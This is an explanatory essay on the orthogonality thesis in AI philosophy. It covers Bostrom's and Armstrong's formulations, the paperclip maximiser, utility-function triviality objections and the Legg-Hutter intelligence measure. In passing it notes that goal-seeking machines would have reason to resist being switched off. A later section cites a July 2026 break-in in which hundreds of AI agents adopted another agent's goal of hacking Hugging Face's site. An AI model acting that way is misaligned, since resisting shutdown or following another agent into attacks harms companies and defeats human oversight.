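# Is the orthogonality thesis empirical or true by definition, and which limits on goals remain?

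## What does the orthogonality thesis say?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. An agent is anything that acts in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, an animal or a program, and its final goals are what it ultimately wants. According to the thesis, a machine far more intelligent than any human could have a goal that every human would find pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary."

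Bostrom argued that a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds, would not necessarily share the values that people associate with wisdom, such as curiosity, benevolence and humility. He thought that people who assume it would are generalizing from a tiny sample of minds. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to have had vastly different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical in design, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. An artificial mind could be very different from both.

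Writers on the dangers of advanced AI have since often used the thesis as a premise. Some critics think it is false. Others think it is true but empty, because it follows from what its defenders mean by "intelligence" and "goal".

### Intelligence as skill at reaching goals

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would lead to a given result. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defends the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", since all that counts is whether the agent achieves its goals across a wide range of situations, regardless of how it works internally.

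The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter put a similar idea into a formula in 2007, which *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) reproduces:

Υ(π) = Σ w_μ V_μ^π, summed over all environments μ in a set E.

Here π is the agent, V_μ^π is how well the agent does in environment μ, and w_μ is that environment's weight in the sum. An agent gets a high Υ by doing well in many environments, especially the heavily weighted ones. No term in the sum measures whether doing well in an environment is worthwhile. Some philosophers use "intelligence" or "rationality" in a thicker sense that includes judging ends as well as means, but Bostrom deliberately uses the thinner sense.

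### The paperclip maximiser and final goals

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) gave what is now the stock example, a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It does this because its well-meaning programmers made a bad mistake when they designed its goals, not out of malice.

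Sources disagree about who first thought of the example. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits Bostrom, while the online encyclopedia entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing on a mailing list. The entry also reports that Yudkowsky had a different accident in mind, in which the developers aim at some other goal and the machine's internal processes produce an arbitrary one. The orthogonality thesis requires only that one machine could have both the goal and the intelligence, however it acquired the goal.

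Making paperclips is the paperclip maximiser's final goal, meaning that it pursues this for its own sake. An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. The same activity can be either. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky supposes that aliens offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. People would find ingenious ways to make paperclips, and they would remember to grow food so that they could keep going. But unlike the maximiser, they would want the clips only for the wealth, and they would stop making them if the aliens stopped paying.

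Bostrom's thesis concerns only final goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that instrumental goals will often coincide. For example, a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips and one whose final goal is to calculate the digits of pi both have reason to stay switched on and to improve themselves. The two might therefore behave alike for a long time, and an onlooker could have trouble telling them apart.

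### Goals as numbers

Economists and computer scientists often represent what an agent wants with a utility function, which gives higher numbers to outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose two machines each control a tonne of steel, and only three things can happen to each tonne.

| Outcome | Utility for the paperclip machine | Utility for the bridge machine |
|---|---|---|
| All the steel becomes paperclips | 10 | 0 |
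| Half becomes paperclips, half a narrow footbridge | 5 | 4 |
| All the steel becomes a wide footbridge | 0 | 10 |

Each machine can start the wire-bending equipment or call in the welders. Both correctly calculate that the wire-bending equipment has an 80% chance of using all the steel for paperclips and a 20% chance of breaking down halfway, which would leave the narrow bridge, and that the welders have a 70% chance of finishing the wide bridge and a 30% chance of ending with the same half-and-half result. Each machine then chooses the plan with the higher expected utility, which is found by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the products. For the paperclip machine, the expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 for the wire-bending plan and 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for the welding plan. For the bridge machine, the values are 0.8 and 8.2. The machines therefore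 make opposite choices, although they agree about every matter of fact.

They used their intelligence to find the two plans and estimate the probabilities, and their final goals are in the columns of the table. We could swap the columns without changing the rest of the reasoning. This is why Armstrong says the thesis would be "trivially true" of an AI built on this pattern, with a utility function that the programmers write as a separate part. He adds that many possible designs, including neural networks, do not follow the pattern, and neither do human beings. These may have no column of numbers to swap.

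### Two axes

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point represents a logically possible agent, subject to some weak constraints (a very simple system might lack the memory for a very complex goal). At a high level of intelligence, the possible agents include machines whose final goal is to maximise paperclips, calculate pi, count the grains of sand on Boracay, or promote human welfare.

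The picture helps, but it should not carry much weight. Intelligence might have a natural order from less to more, though even this assumes that all kinds of intelligence fit on one scale, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. Goals have no such order. Does counting sand come above or below calculating pi? The essay *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* presses this point and concludes that the graph is an awkward analogy. Fortunately the thesis can do without it. For almost every level of intelligence and almost every final goal, the thesis says, there is a possible agent that has both. (Even then "can freely vary" leaves something open, as *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) observes: the pairing might be possible in any environment or only in some.)

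Put this way, the thesis allows intelligence and goals to be statistically related. Similarly, a person of any age can wear dentures, but the old wear them far more often than the young. Readers do seem to mistake the thesis for a claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took it to mean that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between the two. In a second poll, with different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. Both polls were tiny, and the essay acknowledges that some people may have read "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication". Still, the word "orthogonal" makes the mistake easy, since many people use it to mean "uncorrelated".

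### Three kinds of claim

"Every widow once had a spouse" is true by definition. It follows from what "widow" means, so nobody needs a survey to confirm it.

In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday. This is a mathematical existence claim, and we can prove that such a pair exists without checking anyone's date of birth, because there are only 366 possible birthdays. The proof requires more than the definition of "birthday", and the result could easily surprise someone.

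"The 8:15 train usually runs late" is an empirical claim. It could have been false, and we can check it by going to the station or asking someone who has been there.

The orthogonality thesis could be true by definition, a mathematical claim or an empirical one, depending on how one reads it. If "agent" means a planner with a replaceable utility function attached, the thesis is close to true by definition. If the thesis is that the set of all possible programs includes a highly capable one for nearly every goal, it is an existence claim and needs a proof. If it is about the machines people could actually build, it is at least partly empirical. Armstrong says he is addressing "a mainly empirical question", namely which motivations people could actually code into an AI. Yudkowsky calls the thesis an assertion about the logical design space of agents, which sounds like mathematics, but he wants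 it to be "empirically-true-in-practice, not true-by-definition".

Existence claims can also fail, even in a very large space. One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that if it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 such minds, and so that many chances for at least one to have any given property. He admits that the argument is generic. A commenter, in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, replied that there are plenty of integers too, and none of them has two distinct prime factorisations. The reply seems right that size alone does not prove that every goal has a possible agent, because a theorem can rule something out of a space of any size. But the commenter offered no such theorem about minds and goals, only the suspicion that there might be one. Yudkowsky answered that the size of the space was only the first of six arguments, each stronger than the last.

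### Possible, buildable, likely

The word "could" in Bostrom's formulation hides a further ambiguity. Take the paperclip maximiser again. One can ask four different questions about it.

The thesis looks safest as a claim about logical possibility, meaning that one can describe a superintelligent machine with this goal without contradicting oneself. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) reads it this way, stating that an arbitrarily intelligent system can have arbitrary final goals, including catastrophic ones, "without contradiction".

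An agent can be logically consistent but physically impossible. Armstrong's example is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a goal-seeking agent that no computer could run exactly. He therefore asks separately whether an efficient agent with a given goal could exist in our world, leaving aside whether anyone could make it.

An agent with a given combination of intelligence and goals is buildable if human developers, or systems they make, could produce it by some method they could carry out. The laws of physics might permit an arrangement of matter that no engineer would ever find. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis does not imply that it would be "practically easy" to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal, even for people who already knew how to produce the intelligence.

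*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) warns that being able to build something is no reason to expect that we will. A comment on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the same point with an example borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Cars could in principle have any goals, but this has almost no bearing on the goals real cars will have. What is likely also depends on mistakes as well as on what people want, since nobody in Bostrom's story wanted the Earth turned into paperclips.

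A machine that someone is likely to build must be buildable, a buildable machine must be physically possible, and a physically possible one must be logically possible. None of these inferences holds in reverse, so evidence that a machine is unlikely to be built does not show that it is impossible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" and blames the orthogonality thesis for them. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve organisms' needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it must do to survive and flourish. If this is right about organisms, it may give some reason to doubt that developers would arrive at a paperclip maximiser, particularly if they copied the way evolution works. It does not show that a paperclip maximiser without that evolutionary history is logically impossible.

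### Why it matters which claim is true

If an agent is defined as a planner plus a replaceable utility function, then any utility function can be combined with any planner. This is true by definition, so it doesn't establish whether a newly trained system is an agent of that kind. The system's planning and goals may have developed together in training, so that nobody can change one without damaging the other. In that case, the definitional thesis would still be true but would not apply to that system.

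Redefining "intelligence" to exclude anything devoted to paperclips doesn't help either. Yudkowsky replies that an agent able to build Dyson spheres (vast structures around a star that capture its energy) is just as powerful whether or not philosophers call it intelligent.

Armstrong thinks developers can take the thesis mainly as a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals, and that they must therefore work to put those goals in. This warning applies only if the thesis is about machines that someone could build. To find out what goals a particular machine has, its developers would have to examine the machine and how they trained it, because they could not work this out from a definition of "goal" or "intelligence".

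## Does the thesis become trivial if anything can count as a goal?

According to the triviality objection, the orthogonality thesis is true but empty. The objection has some merit, because there is a simple method for describing any behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.

### A utility function for any behaviour

A policy is a rule that takes an agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and gives its next action. For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which all the actions are the ones the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so it maximises expected utility whatever the policy is.

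In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah uses a version of this recipe that awards a point for each prescribed action. He acknowledges that others found it first. One of his examples is a robot that constantly twitches.

Suppose the robot twitches three times, left or right, and before each twitch sees a light that is either on or off. Its policy is left, right, left, whatever the light does. Each step can go four ways (light on or off, twitch left or right), so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. Eight of them fit the policy, one for each pattern of lights. These get utility 1 and the other 56 get 0. A second robot does the same as the first, except that it twitches right on the last step if the light is on. If the light is on half the time, the second robot's expected utility is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The first robot's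 is 1, even though it ignores the light.

A rock is an even easier case. It can only lie there, so every history open to it gets a utility of 1. Any other utility function would fit it equally well. For example, we could call the rock a paperclip maximiser, because it had no alternative that would have led to more paperclips.

The recipe matters because of a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. People have used this theorem and others like it to argue that a very intelligent machine would have to be a utility maximiser, and therefore dangerous. Shah replies that being a utility maximiser rules out no behaviour when the agent ranks whole histories, because we can always put the history the agent actually chose at the top.

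The theorem would rule out some behavior if agents ranked snapshots of the world instead. Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back. No ranking of snapshots explains all three trades, unless the agent prefers having less money. But snapshots leave out much of what people care about. A marathon runner wants to have run the course, and being driven to the finish line wouldn't satisfy that goal. As Shah says, we also have no reason to assume that an AI would care only about snapshots.

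AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* grants that any behaviour fits some utility function, but maintains that the consistency arguments still push agents towards having goals in the ordinary sense. That may be right, but it is a claim about which agents we should expect. If having a goal only means behaving in a way that fits some utility function, every agent still has one trivially.

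### From agents to goals and back

Suppose intelligence is success in reaching one's goals, and we use the recipe to work out what those goals are. Then the twitching robot, the rock and the world chess champion all succeed perfectly. So does the worst chess player in the world, because according to the recipe his goal is to make exactly the moves he makes. The thesis becomes empty, since everyone is equally intelligent and there are no different levels of intelligence to combine with goals.

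However, the recipe doesn't help prove the thesis. It starts with an agent and finds a goal to suit it, so it proves that every agent has some goal. The thesis is that for nearly every goal, there is a highly capable agent that has it. Even if every agent has a goal, there may be goals that no agent has.

A critic could reply that the second claim is almost as trivial as the first. Before its first twitch, the robot with the light has seen one of 2 light patterns, before its second one of 4, and before its third one of 8. That makes 14 situations with two possible twitches in each, so there are 2^14 = 16,384 possible policies for responding to the light. However we score the 64 histories, at least one of these policies has the highest expected score. The same reasoning works for any agent with a finite number of observations, actions and steps. So if any list of responses counts as an agent,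 and following the best list counts as intelligence, then there is a perfectly intelligent agent for every goal.

This is the strongest form of the triviality charge, and it makes the thesis an uninteresting theorem. But the theorem doesn't explain how an agent could get the right list. A complete list for making paperclips would need an entry for every steel shortage, power cut and lawsuit that the machine might meet, in every possible order. No computer could store it. A real agent has to work out what to do about a power cut when it happens, by predicting and planning, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at this. Counting policies can't tell us whether that skill could serve nearly any goal.

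### The goal-space dilemma

Anton Geraschenko, who made the comparison with prime factorisations, had begun that exchange in January 2016 with a more general complaint, *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*. He suspected that defenders of the thesis argue for a "true-but-useless" version and then, without noticing the switch, draw conclusions from a "useful-but-implausible" one.

Geraschenko had asked defenders of the thesis whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have circular preferences, like those of the fruit trader above. They said no, because "goal space", the set of things that may count as goals, excludes such preferences. He wanted to know what else it excludes. If goal space contains every goal that our present understanding of intelligence doesn't rule out, he thinks the thesis is probably false, because a sufficiently intelligent agent would very likely run into further restrictions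 that we haven't thought of, for example once it understood symmetry. If goal space instead contains whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is only that powerful agents can have any of the goals that powerful agents can have. This is a tautology, and it distracts us from finding out which goals those are.

He is clearly right that the thesis is a tautology if a "goal" is defined as whatever an intelligent agent can pursue. The other half of the dilemma is weaker, because he mentions symmetry but offers little else to suggest that the further restrictions exist.

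Yudkowsky answered that he did not see why circular preferences mattered. He said that every argument he knew of that depends on the thesis still works without them, because a paperclip maximiser and a friendly machine should both still be possible. This seems a fair reply about what is at stake, but it leaves open what "any goal" covers.

His article on the thesis uses the aliens who pay for paperclips to give a better test of whether a goal belongs in goal space: could we, or a superintelligent version of us, work out how to achieve it if someone paid us enough? We can apply this test without knowing which goals powerful agents can have, so it avoids the tautology. The strong form of the thesis is then that, for any goal that passes, some agent could pursue it for its own sake and be at least as good at achieving it as the paid worker.

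This could turn out to be false. As an example of what would refute him, Yudkowsky suggests that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake might need a blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and that the blind spot might make it a worse thinker than a worker who makes paperclips for money. He also limits the test to the difficulty of finding outward actions that lead to the goal, because he does not want to win by having "sneakily defined" the problem. If every goal except being nice to all sapient life were especially hard to keep, or to build into a successor, he would count that as evidence against the thesis.

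The discussion under his article suggests that the thesis, stated like this, has content, since two people who understand a tautology wouldn't disagree about how likely it is to be true. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient in its thinking as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced in its technology. He was 99% confident that it is true. A participant he addresses as Paul, apparently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, thought 99% was much too high, even if the thesis required only 50% efficiency. He added that if the thesis failed, it would more likely fail for human values than for paperclips.

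### Which exclusions are fair?

Yudkowsky does exclude some goals. One is "Make paperclips for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips." Making paperclips isn't enough to satisfy this goal, because it also requires the agent to have a particular kind of motive. He restricts the thesis to goals that concern results and don't specify how the agent thinks. This restriction seems fair, because a goal that prescribes a way of thinking obviously limits which agents can have it, and we can identify such a goal by reading it, before we know anything about which agents are possible.

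However, the exclusion does not rule out the recipe's goals. "Twitch left, right, left" does not specify how to think, so a genius or a clockwork toy could do it.

Armstrong says the thesis is false if we take it literally, and he excludes two kinds of goal. The first kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as "I want to be much less efficient!" Again, we can recognise these goals by reading them. The second kind is so complex that it cripples the agent, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. This second exclusion comes closer to Geraschenko's tautology. If we exclude goals because no intelligent agent could function with them, the remaining goals are by definition ones that intelligent agents can have. Armstrong could avoid this by fixing a maximum length for goals in advance. Most of the goals people argue about, including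 making paperclips, would fall far below any sensible maximum.

### Goals that change what the agent does

Armstrong's concession that the thesis is trivial for a machine with a replaceable utility function also points to what is wrong with the recipe. He distinguishes a prescriptive utility function, which the programmers put into the machine and the machine consults, from a descriptive one, which only summarises preferences the agent has anyway. The two steel-processing machines described earlier have prescriptive functions. If we swap their columns of numbers, the paperclip machine calls in the welders. The twitching robot's function is descriptive. Its numbers exist only in our notebook, so the robot will go on twitching even if we change every 1 to 0.

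The concession helps critics less than it might seem to. If a highly intelligent machine with a replaceable utility function could exist, we could give it any goal of reasonable size, and the thesis would follow trivially. But somebody still has to show that a machine built this way could be highly intelligent, and that it would stay so whatever function we gave it. Armstrong, in any case, sets out to defend the thesis without assuming a separate utility function.

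### The definition of intelligence matters too

The thesis can be true by definition if "goal" is defined loosely, or false by definition if "intelligence" is defined narrowly, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted to measure the intelligence of anything from a fly to a chatbot, including machines that cannot follow instructions. They borrowed a method from animal research. Researchers cannot tell a rat what its goal is, so they reward it with food when it does the right thing. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward from the environment. Its score in that environment is the total reward it can expect.

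The overall measure combines the scores from every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains. Simple environments count for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π.

As before, V_μ^π is the score of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The highest scorer is AIXI, the idealised agent mentioned earlier. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) points out that the measure is a theoretical definition that nobody can apply directly to a real agent.

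The reward sets the agent's goal. Legg and Hutter warn that their approach mixes up two abilities, solving a task and finding out what the task is. An agent with a fixed goal of its own has a worse problem, because it might find out what the task is and not care about it.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, showed that an agent that ignores rewards gets a total score of exactly zero. They let rewards range from −1 to 1, so that environments can also punish. Every environment has a mirror image in which each reward has the opposite sign. They measure K with a programming language in which mirror images have programs of equal length, so the two get equal weight. An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way in both. If it earns 0.3 in one, it gets −0.3 in the other, and the two cancel out. The same is true of every pair.

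A machine that would ingeniously turn a planet into paperclips, but never adjusts its behaviour to the rewards, scores zero, the same as the robot that twitches left, right, left. (On the original measure, where rewards run from 0 to 1, both would score above zero by luck.) A shrewder paperclip maximiser would collect rewards whenever they helped it make more paperclips, but it would get no credit for its skill in other cases.

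Alexander and Hutter consider ignoring the minus sign in front of a negative score, which they say would fit Bostrom's thesis better. An agent that reliably seeks out punishment would then count as intelligent. They compare this agent to someone who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every question right. They decline to say which version of the measure is better. The change would not raise the paperclip machine's score, which is zero.

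The score also depends on the programming language used to measure K. Alexander and Hutter note that one could measure chess intelligence by picking a language in which chess environments have the shortest programs. One could presumably also pick a language that favours environments that reward making paperclips, and the same paperclip machine would then score much higher.

So Legg and Hutter's measure is a poor test of the thesis. It measures how well an agent earns whatever rewards it is offered, which is no way to judge an agent that doesn't want those rewards. An agent with a high score could make excellent paperclips if paperclips brought rewards, but only as a means to getting the rewards.

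A better measure would assess an agent's skill separately from what it wants. *General agents contain world models* (2025) goes some way towards this. It defines an agent as a policy that chooses an action based on the history so far and a goal. An optimal agent has the best possible chance of achieving each goal in some set. For a more realistic agent, a failure rate δ limits how far its chances may fall below the best possible, and a depth n limits how complicated a goal can be for this guarantee to hold. We could compare two such agents by their values of δ and n without judging which goals are worth having.

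A paperclip maximiser doesn't take orders, so the definition doesn't fit it exactly. But it has to set itself many instrumental goals, such as getting steel, keeping the power on and winning a lawsuit, and we could judge its intelligence by how well it achieves them.

### What a goal would have to be

Armstrong uses an informal definition: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. He says that what counts as a goal is a very tricky question, and his definition is too broad. A marble would count as having the goal of reaching the bottom of a bowl, because it ends up there wherever in the bowl we drop it.

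The marble does not predict where it will end up, and it has no plan for getting there. For the thesis to be about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, a goal has to play a part in prediction and planning. The agent predicts the results of its possible actions, and the goal determines which prediction it acts on. Knowledge alone would not give the agent a goal. Shah imagines an agent with a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the agent does. He thinks such an agent could count as intelligent without having any goals.

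Putting something in a new situation helps show whether it has a goal. Suppose one robot twitches because a timer drives its motor, and another because its goal is to twitch as often as possible. On a normal day they behave identically. When the battery runs low, the first robot slows down and stops, while the second looks for a charger, and if the charger is behind a locked door, it looks for the key. Once we know the second robot's goal, we can predict this before seeing it happen. We could not have predicted it from the recipe's utility function, because we need to know everything the robot would do before we can write that function down.

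A goal must also be something an agent can fail to achieve. We can say that a bad chess player plays badly because he wants to win. If we instead defined his goal as making whatever moves he makes, he would always achieve it.

These requirements are reasonable, but no one has turned them into a generally accepted definition. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them inside a system. The goals we infer from behaviour depend on what we already assume about agents and goals, and if we look inside, we have to decide what the internal states mean. For instance, part of a network might become active whenever steel is nearby, which could be a desire for steel or just a way of detecting it. They recommend learning from biologists and studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges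 in simulations.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, also treats the definition of a goal as unsettled. It accepts that it would be silly to say a calculator has goals, but finds it increasingly useful to describe AI agents as having them. It cites the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal, hacking the company's site, that came from another AI agent rather than a human. Researchers can already measure how difficult a task such agents can complete about half the time. These measurements don't require a definition of a goal, so they cannot settle whether an agent wants something or only behaves as if it did.

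## What kind of possibility did Bostrom and his defenders have in mind?

People who agree on what a goal is can still disagree about what "could" means in Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He sometimes seems to mean only that the combination involves no contradiction, and at other times that people might be able to build such an agent.

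### What Bostrom wrote

Bostrom's most explicit statements are about logical possibility. When he introduces the graph of intelligence and goals, he says that each point on it represents "a logically possible artificial agent". He repeats the phrase "logically possible" in his fourth footnote, where he also warns against inferring from the thesis that developers could easily give a superintelligence a goal of their choice.

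Elsewhere he talks about engineering. Just before he states the thesis, he claims it would be easier to create an AI that only counts sand or calculates pi than one with human-like values. In his conclusion he says designers might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare or moral goodness, but that it is "no less possible—and probably technically easier" to build one that values only the decimals of pi.

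The footnote does not contradict these remarks. Both machines might be extremely hard to build, even if the pi calculator is slightly easier.

However, the comparison doesn't follow from the thesis, because we could know that both machines are logically possible without knowing which would take more work. Bostrom gives almost no argument for it, except that calculating pi is a simple goal. Simplicity would matter a great deal to programmers who had to write the goal in by hand, but it might matter less to developers who trained a machine on examples.

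The definition, then, gives little support to reading the thesis as a claim about buildable systems. But Bostrom needs that reading for his warning. He wants to persuade people who might build a superintelligence that they cannot "blithely assume" it will share the values we associate with wisdom. If a superintelligent pi calculator were logically possible but nobody could ever make one, we would have nothing to fear from it. Bostrom clearly believes that people could make one, but he doesn't include this in the thesis.

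He also says rather little to show that the combinations are logically possible. One of his reasons is that we can "easily conceive" of a machine whose only goal is to count sand, but being able to conceive of something doesn't show that it is possible. We can conceive of a mathematician announcing an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, even though no such number exists if Goldbach's conjecture is true. His other reason, that an intelligent search for the best plan can serve any goal, is better because it at least suggests how the sand counter's mind would work.

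### Three weak constraints

Bostrom accepts a few exceptions, which he calls weak constraints. A very simple machine couldn't store a very complex goal. A goal also has to be connected to the way the agent makes decisions, so a file called "goals" that no other part of the program reads would not give the machine a goal. Connecting a complicated goal to every decision takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Finally, an intelligent mind that can modify itself and has an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

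Limits on memory and processing power mainly affect unintelligent agents, so they rule out almost nothing at the superintelligent end of the graph. The constraint on self-modifying minds could apply at any level of intelligence, but it limits only how long a combination lasts. A mind that wants to be stupid would still briefly combine intelligence with that goal, so it is an exception to the thesis only if the thesis requires combinations to last.

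Bostrom's text does not settle this. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), which discusses his later book, takes him to suppose that a superintelligence "could be" programmed with final goals that are stable and overwhelming. That is a stronger claim than that such a mind could exist for a moment, and his warning seems to need it, since a paperclip maximiser that lost interest after a minute would do little harm. (Whether the machine's surroundings would allow it to last is another matter.)

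### What if beliefs can motivate?

The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate anyone to act. Believing that it is raining won't make you take an umbrella unless you also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, this answers the objection to the thesis that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that these beliefs would give it certain motives.

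Many philosophers reject Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot motivate, so Bostrom describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do.

The agent might have a desire strong enough to override its motivating beliefs. A machine might believe that it is wrong to turn people into paperclips and feel some reluctance, but want the paperclips more. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* expects a staunch moral realist, who believes in objective moral facts, to reply that moral beliefs are likely to override competing desires. This may be true of some minds. But to refute the thesis, the realist would have to show that moral beliefs outweigh every rival desire in every highly intelligent mind, yet people often seem to do things they believe are wrong.

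High intelligence might also come without the motivating beliefs. A machine might know all about metallurgy and contract law without having any beliefs about what is good. The blog post compares this with the philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument that natural selection favours whatever helps genes survive, and that false beliefs might sometimes help more than true ones. Similarly, a machine might get what it wants without having true beliefs about everything. The post objects that humans would guide the development of AI and would presumably want it to believe the truth.

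The objection is reasonable if the thesis is about machines that people are likely to build, but much weaker if the thesis is about what is logically possible. Even if every developer in history gave their machines true moral beliefs, it would not follow that intelligence requires them. The post itself grants that Bostrom's claim is hard to defeat.

Bostrom's third suggestion is that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire. He offers "optimization process" as a more neutral name for such a system. A theory about how beliefs motivate would not apply to it.

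A program can design radio antennas by making thousands of random changes to a design, testing each version in a simulation, keeping the ones with the best reception and starting again from those. It seems odd to say that this program believes or desires anything. Yet if we change the test from reception to weight, it will design light antennas instead. Perhaps a similar but far more capable process could pursue any goal for which we could write a test.

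According to the blog post, it is hard to imagine an AI with no counterpart of a belief or desire, partly because it is unclear what would count as a counterpart. The antenna program's test, for example, does roughly what a desire does.

Bostrom says this third possibility would save the thesis if the alien system could be built to pursue any given final goal. A more serious problem is that this condition presupposes an answer to our original question, whether a highly intelligent system could have any given goal. The suggestion avoids an objection based on human psychology but gives no independent reason to believe the thesis.

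The word "build" here is only weak evidence that Bostrom meant buildable systems all along, because his argument would work just as well if the alien system had come about by accident.

### Armstrong's restricted thesis

Armstrong is more careful to separate what could exist from what we could build. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, apart from goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex for the agent to handle. He leaves out lower levels of intelligence because we can always make an agent stupider. He also doesn't claim that an agent's goals and intelligence could change freely over time.

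He then considers two senses of "can exist". The first is that the agent could exist in theory, which he argues includes agents that could exist in our universe. The second is that we could build the agent, assuming we could build an AI at all. He does not claim to prove the thesis in the second sense, but defends the weaker claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals of agents we could build. He thinks this has nearly all the same practical implications.

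Armstrong calls the question mainly empirical, but he also says that his arguments are all theoretical. These claims are consistent, because an engineer can also calculate whether a bridge will stand before anyone builds it, although the calculation could be wrong and the finished bridge would be better evidence. The closest thing to data in Armstrong's introduction is a list of famous scientists. Oppenheimer was on the left and von Neumann on the right, Darwin was humanitarian, Newton was vindictive, and Ted Kaczynski was a mathematician who became the Unabomber. The list shows that very clever people can have very different ethics, but Armstrong chose the names for their variety, so it can't show how closely cleverness and ethics are related among scientists in general.

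He distinguishes two opposing views, and evidence for either would show that he was wrong about buildable agents. According to Convergence, every superintelligence that humans designed would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of goals people have now. According to Incompleteness, there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence we designed could have.

Suppose developers could make a superintelligence pursue wealth, paperclips, revenge or almost anything else, but could never make it care about other beings for their own sake. Convergence would be false, because a huge variety of goals would remain. But Incompleteness would be true, and Armstrong acknowledges that this is enough to contradict the thesis. He argues mainly against Convergence, the view people usually discuss, and admits that his argument is weaker against Incompleteness. This weakness matters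 because Incompleteness is the less demanding of the two claims that would prove him wrong.

### Yudkowsky's three forms

Yudkowsky takes the thesis to be about the space of possible agent designs, whether or not anyone would want to build the agents. He mentions three strengths of the thesis.

He uses the name "ultraweak" without defining it, when considering whether the sheer number of possible minds also shows that some believe 2 + 2 = 5. Perhaps it does, but those minds might be feeble, defective in other ways, very complicated to specify or unlikely ever to occur. The ultraweak form therefore seems to be that some possible mind has the goal, however bad that mind is at pursuing it.

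In its weak form, the thesis is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent optimises for it. A goal is tractable if humans could work out how to pursue it when aliens paid them to. Forcing a cryptographic hash of the entire universe's state to equal zero is not tractable, however much the aliens offer.

The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated. On this view, pursuing the goal for its own sake is no harder than working out how to achieve it. If every paperclip maximiser needed the blind spot that Yudkowsky imagines, the strong form would be false, but the weak form could still be true.

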